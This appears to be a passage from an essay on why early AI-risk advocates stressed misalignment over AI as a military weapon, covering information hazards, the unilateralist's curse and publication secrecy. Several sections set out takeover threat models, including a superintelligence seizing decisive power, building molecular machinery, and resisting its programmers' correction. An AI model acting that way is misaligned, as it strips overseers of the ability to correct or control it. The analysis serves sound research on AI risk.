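In 2011, Bostrom used the example of nuclear weapons to argue that a country can lose by inventing things too early. Suppose a state is far ahead of its enemies but can't keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. If it rushes to the next generation, its lead stays the same, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Hurrying to build the fission bomb might then be counterproductive for a country with overwhelming conventional forces. Technology may also reach a ceiling, at which point the leader has nothing left to invent and everyone else catches up.

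An adviser could put this argument to a defence ministry in the ministry's own terms, but it is weakest for superhuman AI. It depends on rivals surviving long enough to copy what the leader has built, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would let the leader stop them. A ministry that believed in such an advantage would have no reason to accept Bostrom's advice to go slowly, unless it also feared losing control of the AI.

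### A memo from al-Qaeda

In at least one document, a man planning mass murder credited his enemy's warnings for an idea. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to Mohammed Atef, its military chief, about biological and chemical weapons. An article published by the Combating Terrorism Center (2010), a research institute at West Point, quotes the message, which came from a computer found in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", by saying again and again how simple they were to make. The two men started a small programme the next month, after studying Western publications.

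Zawahiri's account closely matches Bostrom's attention hazard. The information was already public, and the repeated expressions of concern drew attention to it. The account is also better evidence than most stories of this kind, because Zawahiri wrote it at the time, to a colleague, and had no obvious reason to give Western officials undeserved credit.

Still, the warnings did not create al-Qaeda's wish for such weapons. Harmouch (2026) reports that the group's leaders regarded getting chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an obligation years before the attacks of September 2001. Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty. The two accounts are compatible if the leaders already wanted some weapon of mass destruction and the warnings helped them choose which kind to try. The leaders also drew inspiration from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the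 Tokyo subway, which newspapers around the world had reported.

The warnings also had benefits. In *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, Clarke (1999), who worked in the White House, described how the United States began its first national effort to defend itself against biological weapons in 1998. He wrote that some people thought the programme too weak, while many others thought it exaggerated the threat. Officials could hardly have persuaded those sceptics to pay for vaccines without talking about the danger. Whether the talk did more good than harm depends on how much it helped the country prepare and how much it encouraged attackers. Zawahiri's message is evidence only of its effect on attackers.

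The memo is also much more relevant to warnings that AI may soon help small groups make pathogens than to other ways of framing AI as a weapon. The weapons caught Zawahiri's attention because they seemed easy to make, and these warnings carry a similar message. The early advocates wrote mostly about superhuman machines, which no terrorist group in 1999 or 2010 could have built, so their work would have taught a terrorist nothing he could use. Governments were the readers to worry about, and Szilárd's letter is the closer precedent for them.

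### Why one optimist is enough

Joliot-Curie's refusal illustrates a problem that Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas described in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an Oxford working paper (2013). Suppose several people can each do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a discovery. They all want what is best for the world, but they judge the consequences separately and sometimes get them wrong. The discovery comes out if even one of them publishes it, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing, and that person is likely to be too optimistic. This happens even though their errors are not biased in either direction, and it gets worse as the group grows.

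This idea is adapted from the winner's curse in auctions. If many companies bid for an oil field and their estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated how much oil there is.

In their model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if publishing would do harm. Each of N people sees V plus a random error, and publishes if the result looks positive. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful publication for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

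P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm from publishing equals the size of a typical error. One person acting alone then publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes rises to 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. If twenty writers in 2010 had each considered explaining how a state could use superhuman AI to disarm its rivals, at least one would almost certainly have published the explanation, even if doing so was harmful.

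Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and described several ways to do so. They can share their reasoning before anyone acts. Someone who can't consult the others can imagine being the only one in favour and ask whether the plan still looks good. In a version of the model where good and bad publications are equally common, a person should publish only if the estimated value is above 0.54 with one colleague, or above 1 with three. People can also follow the group's decision even if they privately disagree, perhaps by holding a vote or guessing how one would go.

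Scientists have sometimes exercised this kind of discretion. In 1974 American microbiologists voluntarily suspended research on recombinant DNA until they met to discuss its safety at Asilomar, California, the following February. In the early 2000s, after some people worried that two studies might help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. The agreement mostly covered technical papers, so it addressed a data hazard. The corresponding norm among people who worry about AI is to show a draft to others before publishing it, and to treat their alarm as evidence that publishing it could be harmful.

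Consultation may spread the very information in dispute, and it raises the question of whom to ask. Bostrom and colleagues noted that one might want to include everyone the decision affects, not only the people able to make it. A few researchers in Oxford and California would be a very narrow group to decide what governments should hear about AI. They had also read one another's work for years, and if they all shared a mistaken fear of how officials would react, a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

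A strict norm of caution can produce the opposite bias. The essay *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* asks researchers to respect a colleague's belief that something is dangerous to spread, even if they find that colleague's view of AI risk ridiculous, because nobody knows whose view is right. But if each of twenty people can block a publication, the most pessimistic person decides the outcome. By the same formula, if a publication would do as much good as the earlier one did harm, there is a 97% chance that at least one person will wrongly object to it. Bostrom and colleagues also covered such cases, using the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

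The most serious objection to the principle comes from history, as Bostrom and colleagues admitted. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who ignored the majority. When Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* centres on this objection. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The second reply raises a practical question about the early advocates, because it is not obvious that too many people were speaking out on a subject most academics were ignoring.

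### Openness in AI development

Bostrom later applied similar reasoning to AI laboratories. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he asked whether developers should release their code and scientific findings. He expected openness to do good in the short and medium term, because more people could use existing techniques, but he had doubts about the last stage before superhuman AI. If all laboratories have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their data and computing power, and more of them will be close to the leader.

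A smaller lead makes it harder for the leader to stop. Suppose a team has a working system and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can wait if its lead is two years, but if its lead is only two months, waiting means letting somebody less careful go first. The same is true if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, because only a team with a large lead could use the slower version for a while without being overtaken.

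Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was almost entirely good, and that openness about a project's goals could reduce rivals' fear of losing. He expected openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can do and how soon it will do more, to have mixed effects. It would help societies prepare, but it could also intensify the race, and it would make it easier for a government to see when and where to take over a leading project. A writer who followed this advice would have explained the control problem to everyone and been more careful about announcing how close powerful AI was.

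He also saw that timing matters. Anything a laboratory publishes long before the final stage will probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness about science may do little harm. This is less reassuring about describing AI as a weapon. People feared that doing so would lead governments to start investing sooner, and that harm would remain even if everyone would have heard the idea eventually.

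In the paper itself, Bostrom mentioned autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, the suppression of protest, and robots that might track nuclear submarines and so weaken deterrence. By then, he evidently thought the military uses of AI could be mentioned in an academic journal.

### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

The best-known case of secrecy among AI-risk researchers came in November 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Nate Soares, its executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

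Soares worried mainly that research on controlling AI might also help people build it. MIRI was trying to replace vague ideas about goals and reasoning with precise ones. He thought the results might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and so makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. But the results might instead resemble probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. Since it could take years to find out where an insight led, he favoured long delays before publishing.

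The other reasons were more mundane. Researchers said they avoided whole lines of thought when they had to worry about whether the results would be safe to share, and thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders took time. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much, because practising machine learning researchers did not use MIRI's theories and he often met people who had misunderstood its papers.

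This policy is poor evidence about why early advocates said little about AI as a weapon. It concerned technical insights that might speed up AI, not what to tell the public or governments about military power, and it came three years after the early period ended. MIRI had published technical papers freely until then. The policy does show that people from the same institute took information hazards seriously enough to give up publications, which research groups normally use to prove their worth to donors and colleagues.

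OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, according to its charter, which Axios quoted in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the reporter that MIRI's move to secrecy would at least produce evidence about what happens when an institute does this. In 2024, however, MIRI turned towards policy work and public outreach.

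### Leaving AI's power unadvertised

Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Orthogonal, went further than the MIRI policy, which protected particular insights. Leake suggested, while saying "not sure!", that it may be better not to tell the public at all that AI is powerful. Leake wrote this after OpenAI had turned its language models into a popular product, and considered the resulting public frenzy worse than the models themselves.

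The argument is that when people, companies and states learn how powerful AI is, some will be frightened and others will want to build it. If a single strong builder can kill everyone, the frightened ones must stop every builder. Leake added that if nobody advertises AI's power, the people who recognise it will disproportionately be those who have thought hard about it on their own, who are also more likely to see the danger.

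Leake introduced the word "exfohazard" for information that does not harm the person who learns it but becomes dangerous once many people know it. On this view, the statement that AI could be very powerful and a statement about disarming rivals would both be exfohazards.

Leake's reasoning has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, with builders in place of publishers. Like the race model, it also assumes that several competitors could build dangerous AI. If only a few very large organisations can build it, a frightened government has a much better chance of stopping them, but only once someone tells it what they are building. The claim that silence would leave the knowledge in wiser hands is also doubtful. Executives and engineers who hope to profit from AI are among the people with the strongest reasons to study its power unprompted, so silence would keep the knowledge from voters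 more reliably than from them.

Leake's view is useful to the history of the early advocates mainly as a contrast. Yudkowsky and Bostrom openly warned that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity, which they could not have done if they had been as discreet as Leake recommends. If they held anything back, it was who might use AI and for what, and the readers who needed protecting from that idea could have worked it out from what they did publish.

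### Whether secrecy hurts the wrong side

Secrecy may slow allies more than adversaries. A small community of researchers makes progress by sharing half-finished ideas quickly, because nobody can tell in advance which stranger will be able to complete them. If its members keep results to themselves, ideas spread slowly and unreliably, through rumour and private negotiation. A large company or an intelligence agency is better placed because it can keep its own secrets and, once it learns of an outsider's idea, share it internally without letting it back out. It then has ideas that friendly researchers lack, including some that came from their own community.

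Supporters of secrecy can answer that a delay is worthwhile even if the secret eventually gets out, particularly when a few years might be enough to make progress on the control problem. They can also be selective about what they withhold, as Bostrom was when he separated safety techniques from capabilities. Soares observed that almost nobody was using MIRI's results, so withholding them did little harm to its allies, though it also did little to hinder adversaries.

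The objection has less force against silence about weapons. Mathematicians trying to keep an AI's goals stable did not need an essay on disarming nuclear rivals. People studying treaties, inspections and government control did need one, but there were very few of them before 2015. Inspections are hard to design when colleagues prefer not to describe the danger. Shulman and Armstrong could compare AI treaties with nuclear ones only because they were willing to say publicly what a state might gain by cheating.

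In 2016, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy argued for publishing dangerous ideas. Their paper, *Unethical Research*, offered general guidelines for creating a malevolent AI. They followed the example of computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and defenders learn from both. They wrote that hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make AI safe, but that they knew of none on how someone might deliberately make it dangerous. They listed those who might want to, including militaries seeking dominance, governments seeking hegemony, companies seeking monopoly, criminals and doomsday cults. They also described conditions that would help such people, including closed-source code and the lack of any oversight board.

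An advocate of discretion might reply that the comparison with computer security makes publication look safer than it would be for AI. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can tell its maker privately, allow ninety days for a repair, and then publish. Nobody can repair the world's vulnerability to a hostile superhuman AI that quickly, so a published attack might remain useful for a very long time. Bostrom's warning about defenders who advertise their worst weaknesses also applies here.

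Pistono and Yampolskiy gave guidelines rather than instructions. Their list of militaries and governments was at most an attention hazard, and probably a small one, because generals already know that armies seek dominance. Legislators, on the other hand, could act on the point about oversight boards. Defenders learn more than attackers from this kind of talk about AI as a weapon, while roughly the opposite is true of the message that the first country to build superhuman AI will be able to disarm all the others.

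## The simpler explanation that misalignment looked like the larger danger

Early advocates may have written mostly about misalignment simply because they thought it was the larger danger. Unlike explanations based on the fear of an arms race or a norm of discretion, this one doesn't assume that they held anything back.

Early AI-risk advocates argued roughly that AI more capable than humans would have decisive power over the world, and that nobody knew how to give such a system the goals its makers intended. The outcome would therefore depend little on what the builder wanted, whether the builder was a charity or a dictator. They concluded that people who cared about the outcome should work on the control problem before worrying about who would build the system.

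### From decisive power to the control problem

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for the danger of misalignment in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the chapter he drafted in 2006 for Bostrom and Ćirković's volume. He thought people underestimated intelligence because the word made them think of a clever professor instead of the human species. People who claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, he argued, forget that human intelligence produced guns. He wrote that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human. He thought AI was unlikely to climb that far and then stop within the human range.

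He also expected such a system to be fast. He calculated that physics would allow a brain to work a million times faster than a human one, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined this mind designing proteins, having a laboratory make them, and using them to build molecular machinery within about a week, which at that speed would give it more than 19,000 years to think. Yudkowsky admitted he was guessing at the route, but argued that an AI with such machinery would have no use for robot armies or blackmail, and no need to hate anyone, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

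Yudkowsky illustrated how builders can be wrong about an AI's goals with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified 100 more perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test missed the error because the test photographs followed the same pattern. Yudkowsky expected the same problem with an AI's goals, and he thought an AI that had become smarter than its programmers might also resist correction.

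Builders could also succeed technically but want the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example was communism, whose first supporters expected it to make people happy. A programmer who built an AI to impose communism, or libertarianism, would commit it to a method it could not abandon if people turned out to be miserable. Yudkowsky thus treated even a political takeover by AI mainly as an honest mistake.

The plainest statement that intentions would not matter is in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Without a technical solution, he wrote, the intentions of a superintelligence's designer "will be irrelevant to the outcome". He compared arguing about an AI's proper goals to planning the victory party before the revolution. He also listed several ways to wipe out humanity that were easier than building a safe AI, including trying out designs until some combination began to improve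 itself, without understanding why it worked. Faster computers would make this easier without making the result safe. This approach requires no malice, and malicious people who tried it would have no more control over the result than anyone else.

Yudkowsky's practical conclusion depended on how many people each plan needed. Some plans need only a small group with money, some need most of the world to cooperate, and some fail if a single person refuses. He expected that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would determine the future. A small group could therefore succeed in principle by getting one system right, provided it did so on the first attempt and before anyone less careful reached the threshold. Raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

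In the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues also favored Friendly AI over restriction as their main approach. They noted that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested regulating and restricting AI worldwide. They answered that well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks, and that competition and the prospect of such benefits would undermine a restrictive treaty. They also argued that reducing the risk would get easier as advanced AI came closer, so early effort should go to work whose benefits would build up over time.

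Early advocates had little enthusiasm for regulation from the start. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology), and a plus sign beside selective support. Later in the text, he called limits on the use of supercomputers for AI research "a proposal of dubious benefit" that AI researchers would fight fiercely. He pointed out that the raw material for AI was already in people's wristwatches and dishwashers. But if AI improved slowly and no single careless project could destroy the world, he thought governments might usefully make researchers report their safety plans, or penalise those whose systems did damage.

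### Bostrom's ranking of catastrophes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, in rough order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, ahead of an engineered virus. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and did not claim much confidence in it.

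The list shows that Bostrom did not generally rank accidents above malice. He placed accidental misuse of nanotechnology sixth, well below deliberate misuse, because engineers could prevent accidents in many ways, such as making tiny robots depend on a chemical not found in nature. Defending against a deliberate attack looked much harder than launching one. He described extinction from superintelligence as the result of a programming mistake and mentioned no hostile user. If he thought engineers knew how to prevent accidents with nanotechnology but not with AI, both rankings follow from the same honest assessment of risk.

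Bostrom also discussed arms races openly. He wrote that states with nanotechnology might have strong incentives to keep building weapons and to strike first, and that predicting the nuclear arms race had not prevented it. He wanted the public to know more about such risks. He would hardly have published this if he had a general rule against describing new technologies as weapons, though he could have had a narrower rule about AI.

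A narrower rule would have made less sense in 2002 than later, because Bostrom then wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He thought it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. Someone with that view has less reason to worry that talk of military power will bring AI sooner, although a careless race would still be a concern.

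Bostrom also considered a future in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The group might set up a permanent world government that reflected only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". He put this on a separate list of futures in which civilisation advances but realises only a small part of its potential. He ranked it just below a superintelligence with faulty goals, and thought that the futures on this list had substantial probability. He had therefore described AI in print as a source of absolute power for its owners nine years before Shulman and Armstrong's post on military competition.

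By 2014 AI had moved to the centre of Bostrom's work. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* summarised *Superintelligence* as arguing that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. A commentary on the book from IEET, an institute for technology ethics, discussed what Bostrom called perverse instantiation, in which an AI carries out a harmless-sounding goal in a way that appals the people who set it. The calculator example had described the same problem, which Bostrom had now named and explained more fully.

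### Existing experts, available skills and the weight of extinction

Early advocates had another ordinary reason to leave war and terrorism to others. Governments already paid many people to study both. Bostrom wrote that he had nothing to add to the vast literature on the strategy and politics of nuclear war. But he complained that scholars had done more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risk.

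The control problem was even more neglected. In 2006 Yudkowsky could find only brief, unconnected papers on it, most of which had nothing in common except a reference to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The one prominent exception he knew of was a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which mentioned the intelligence explosion in its final chapter and called for more research. He did not expect other AI researchers to fill the gap soon. They had developed a taboo against discussing human-level AI after decades of embarrassing promises, and they tended to assume that anyone working on its safety was claiming to have nearly built it.

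A newcomer with a few years to work could thus expect to contribute more to the control problem than to counterterrorism. But this explains only part of the emphasis on control. Defence experts studied missiles and insurgents, but hardly any studied what a state might do with superhuman AI. That subject was about as neglected as the control problem, so a newcomer could have contributed just as much to it.

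Skills mattered too, particularly in California. Yudkowsky was interested in programming, probability theory and the design of minds. He wrote that he had considered both AI and human intelligence enhancement at the start of his career, and chose AI because he did not expect useful enhancement to arrive in time. He thought political movements took decades, needed luck, and demanded more than one person's whole life. Someone with those talents and that opinion of politics would naturally work on goal systems. This explanation fits Oxford less well, since a philosopher like Bostrom was not obviously better equipped to program a machine's goals than to analyse a treaty.

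The early advocates also gave far more weight to extinction than to disasters humanity could recover from. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, was to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. He noted that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not count as such a disaster, though it would be terrible for the people in the targeted cities.

Even someone who counts only people now alive can rank AI as a far larger danger than terrorism. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a terrorist attack that kills a million people and a 1% chance that AI kills all six billion people alive in 2002. The expected deaths are 100,000 from the attack and 60 million from AI, a ratio of 600 to 1. Counting future generations, as Bostrom did, makes the ratio enormously larger.

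This is a good reason to spend little time on drones and chatbot fraud, but not to neglect a dictator with a superintelligence. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count as an existential disaster, even if everyone survived it. To rank a misaligned AI above such a tyranny, early advocates also had to claim that nobody, including a tyrant, could control the system.

### If builders partly solve the control problem

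That claim is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because control may not be all or nothing. Let c be the chance that the first superhuman AI does what its holder wants, and h the chance that a holder who has control uses it catastrophically. The total chance of catastrophe is then

(1 − c) + c × h

if every loss of control is catastrophic. Suppose c is 5% and h is 50%. The chance of catastrophe is 97.5%, and replacing every dangerous holder with a saint would reduce it only to 95%. Raising c by ten percentage points would do more good, reducing it to 92.5%. Now suppose that researchers make good progress and c rises to 80%. The chance of catastrophe is 60%, and replacing the dangerous holders would cut it to 20%.

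Someone who thought in 2006 that almost nobody could control a superhuman AI was therefore right, by their own estimates, to stress control. But the better the early advocates' research went, the more it would matter who controlled the AI. If h is close to 100%, work on control achieves almost nothing, because it replaces an accident with a deliberate catastrophe. So the early advocates' priorities also depended on some confidence that whoever built such an AI first would mean well. Yudkowsky had that confidence, and it was part of his reason for setting aside the risk from terrorists.

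Yudkowsky accepted that goals still matter once control works. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he warned that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail at the last step, by giving its AI something bad to do. He wrote that most successful revolutions fail at being nice and go on to wreak havoc. He expected this failure to be rarer than earlier ones only because a project must get through all the earlier steps first. He proposed a goal that favoured nobody, but it would help only if the winning project chose to adopt it.

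Some later writers discuss these dangers at much greater length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up research might compress a century of technological progress into a few years. The resulting challenges could include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. An autocrat needs AI that obeys, so at least the danger of autocracy gets worse as control over AI improves.

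### If progress is slow

The argument also relies on a sudden leap in capability. Jebari and Lundborg (2019) questioned this in *The intelligence explosion revisited* by separating intelligence from what they called techne, roughly the ability to solve problems using tools and know-how. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, but techne has improved greatly and varies more from person to person. If machines overtake people in techne, they would probably overtake the least skilled long before the most skilled, and human organisations might be able to control AI throughout this long transition. Jebari and Lundborg concluded that people should work out how to control AI instead of assuming that they cannot.

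Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in AI progress were likely, though he declined to give a narrow confidence interval. He argued that wrongly planning for slow progress was the worse mistake, because people who did so would have no second chance if a jump came. People who prepared for a jump that never came would still have learned how to build safe systems, and could then try to get most AI projects to use that knowledge.

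This is a sound reason to work on the control problem under uncertainty, but it leaves out misuse. In a slow transition, people would have years to misuse AI systems that were useful and obedient but far too weak to take over the world. Knowing how to keep a superintelligence's goals stable would not stop a criminal from using one of these weaker systems. Yudkowsky discussed this only briefly in his chapter. He wrote that in the slow case, a minority of bad actors could do damage but could not cause a global catastrophe, much as in the centuries before nuclear and biological weapons.

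That reassurance is doubtful on the early advocates' own assumptions. Bostrom's 2002 list of possible causes of extinction included a virus engineered by a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic." An AI system that was good at biology might help such a person make one, without an intelligence explosion or any loss of control. Bostrom listed the virus and the badly programmed superintelligence separately and did not consider that AI might make the virus easier to design. The omission is understandable, since no AI system could do this in 2002, and it is easier to explain as a failure of foresight than as a secret.

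### Hibbard's question about enforcement

Even if safety research succeeded, careless or hostile builders might ignore it. Hibbard, whose proposal about smiling faces Yudkowsky had criticised, raised this problem in a May 2006 email, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that Yudkowsky was very clear about the need for a particular safe design and equally clear about his "contempt for government regulation to enforce your design". Hibbard asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce the design except through government action?

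Hibbard had argued with the institute about this before. On his web page *SIAI critique*, he accuses it of contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public. He also writes that the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI and that he did, which suggests its members were at least willing to look at one.

The chapter Yudkowsky finished drafting that August contains a partial answer. If the first superintelligence determines the future, nobody has to impose a design on later builders, because a Friendly AI would already be powerful enough to deal with them. He wrote that success on Friendly AI should help with nearly every other danger, including nanotechnology. So he could worry a great deal about malicious people and still believe that the best defence against them was to solve the control problem first.

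But anyone who gives this answer accepts much of Hibbard's point. The plan would let one small group, for a time, choose the goals of the most powerful system on Earth, and everyone else would have to trust that group. Governments that understood the plan would have reason to see it as a bid for power, however generous the intended goal. The early advocates wrote far more about how to make such a system safe than about why anyone should accept them as its builders.

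### What the explanation predicts

If the early advocates believed what they wrote, their letters to donors, internal plans and conversations with colleagues should also rank misalignment above the deliberate use of AI by states or terrorists. More discussion of military advantage in private than in print would suggest that they were holding back. A small difference would prove little, because people simplify their views for the public. A private remark about arms races also wouldn't show insincerity if the speaker still thought a race would most likely end in an accident, as Shulman and Armstrong said publicly.

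Advocates who sincerely believed misalignment was the larger danger should also keep emphasizing it once governments are already racing to build AI. Someone who had kept quiet for fear of starting a race would then have much less reason to do so, and could begin to speak freely about AI as a weapon. Sincere believers might well talk more about governments than before, since a race leaves less time to solve the control problem. But they would still consider misalignment the larger danger, because they would expect the winning government to lose control of its AI.

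## The case against reticence

Some people who feared advanced AI thought advocates should describe the danger plainly, whatever governments might do with the warning. They expected silence to do more harm than a misunderstood warning. Most of their arguments date from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when politicians began to ask about AI, but LessWrong members were already debating the question in 2017.

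### An early exchange on LessWrong

In spring 2017 the BBC series Doctor Who showed one episode about a misaligned AI that tries to maximise smiles, and another about aliens who rehearse an invasion of Earth with conscious simulations. The episodes prompted a LessWrong member to start a discussion, *AGI and Mainstream Culture*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with general human-level ability.) Most people still associated the subject with the Terminator films and found it laughable. The member argued that if people came to see AGI as a serious contest whose winner could take over the world, an arms race would start sooner and safety research would have less time to catch up. The member wasn't sure this argument was right, since publicity would also attract researchers and government money.

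One critic replied that publicity would affect safety research more directly than it would affect the odds of a race, and that advocates were spreading awareness of the risk, not of what AI could do. The critic also asked how anyone knew that awareness among political leaders would lead to a race instead of cooperation. Another member argued that the atomic scientists' federation had not prevented the nuclear arms race, which slackened only when Russia could no longer keep up. The critic answered that this was only one case.

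Distinguishing risk from capability doesn't help much if, as Karnofsky later warned, "dangerous" also suggests "powerful". The question about political leaders is much harder, and people were still arguing about it eight years later. The thread also produced a compromise, to educate AI researchers and no one else. That would work only if the researchers did not tell their governments.

### Four reasons to speak plainly

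In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about superhuman AI. Soares, as MIRI's director, had announced its policy of keeping technical results secret. Some people had advised advocates to hide their fear of extinction and talk instead about lost jobs, terrorists using ChatGPT to make bioweapons, or the water that data centres consume. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, gives four reasons for rejecting this advice.

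Critics of reticence argued first that it would undermine trust. In their view, people are good at spotting dishonesty, and someone who campaigns on an issue they privately consider secondary will tend to make arguments that look slightly off, for the same reasons they consider it secondary. Listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something, and will stop treating them as an ally or a reliable source.

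Second, softening the message is probably unnecessary. Soares had been meeting elected officials since mid-2023, and found that they responded far better to frank talk about superintelligence than to attempts to steer the conversation towards deepfakes.

The third reason was that a remedy for one danger may do nothing about another. Making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA would hinder a terrorist, but it would not slow down a company that was building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that the issues partly overlap, but thought governments were very unlikely to find the right response by chance to a problem they had not considered. MIRI had made a similar argument in its 2024 communications strategy. Legislators normally compromise, and MIRI expected them to resist weakening a strong law until it was useless only if they understood that misaligned AI could kill their own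 children.

Finally, advocates might not have many years to start with familiar worries and work up to the risk of extinction. The heads of AI companies were saying that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not know whether they were wrong.

### Whether listeners notice a softened message

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) illustrated the argument from trust with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By Soares's account, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction. He thought such a mild bill looked suspicious coming from people with such an extreme fear, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation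 would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said that it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares took these remarks to show that politicians thought the aim was to regulate an ordinary industry.

A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded the opposite, that it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares conceded that the evidence fitted both views. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which of the bill's opponents would have changed sides.

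Leahy and Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture and wanted all work towards AGI to stop, made a moral argument against reticence in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They said such concealment also hurt those who spoke openly. When they called for a halt, they often heard that most people in AI safety disagreed, and they blamed colleagues who agreed with them only in private.

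Some of those colleagues did disagree. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of catastrophe at about 35%. He thought an American order to pause the training of larger models would reduce it to 25%, while a good regulatory agency might reduce it to 5%. He therefore had an honest reason not to campaign for the pause. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected to the definition of lying. He said that if he doesn't mention taking iron supplements once a week, people will wrongly assume he takes none, but he hasn't lied to them.

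The argument from trust applies most clearly to an adviser who worries most about extinction but talks to senators about terrorists. It applies less to the early advocates. If Yudkowsky thought misalignment was the main danger, he was campaigning on the issue he cared about most, and any silence about military power left out a secondary concern. An official might still have noticed the gap by asking the obvious question of what a country could do with such a machine if it worked.

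### What politicians said when somebody told them

Soares's best-known evidence comes from a dinner in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest statement was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. An elected official at the table said he had a much bigger worry, that AI systems would improve themselves until they wiped out humanity. He thought this could start in as little as three years.

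Soares could not name the official or share all the details, and sceptics told him that politicians say whatever their supporters want to hear. The reception of his book is easier to check. Of the seven national security professionals he remembered approaching for endorsements, five praised it strongly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, gave qualified support, and the seventh said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to praise it publicly. Shlegeris thought Washington had become receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as summer 2023.

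The British campaign group ControlAI has gathered more systematic evidence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, describes meetings between late 2024 and May 2025. People had told the group that lawmakers would never support a statement that mentioned extinction, but one in three of those she met did. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that the group had 125 signatures by May 2026 and discloses its authors' ties to the group.

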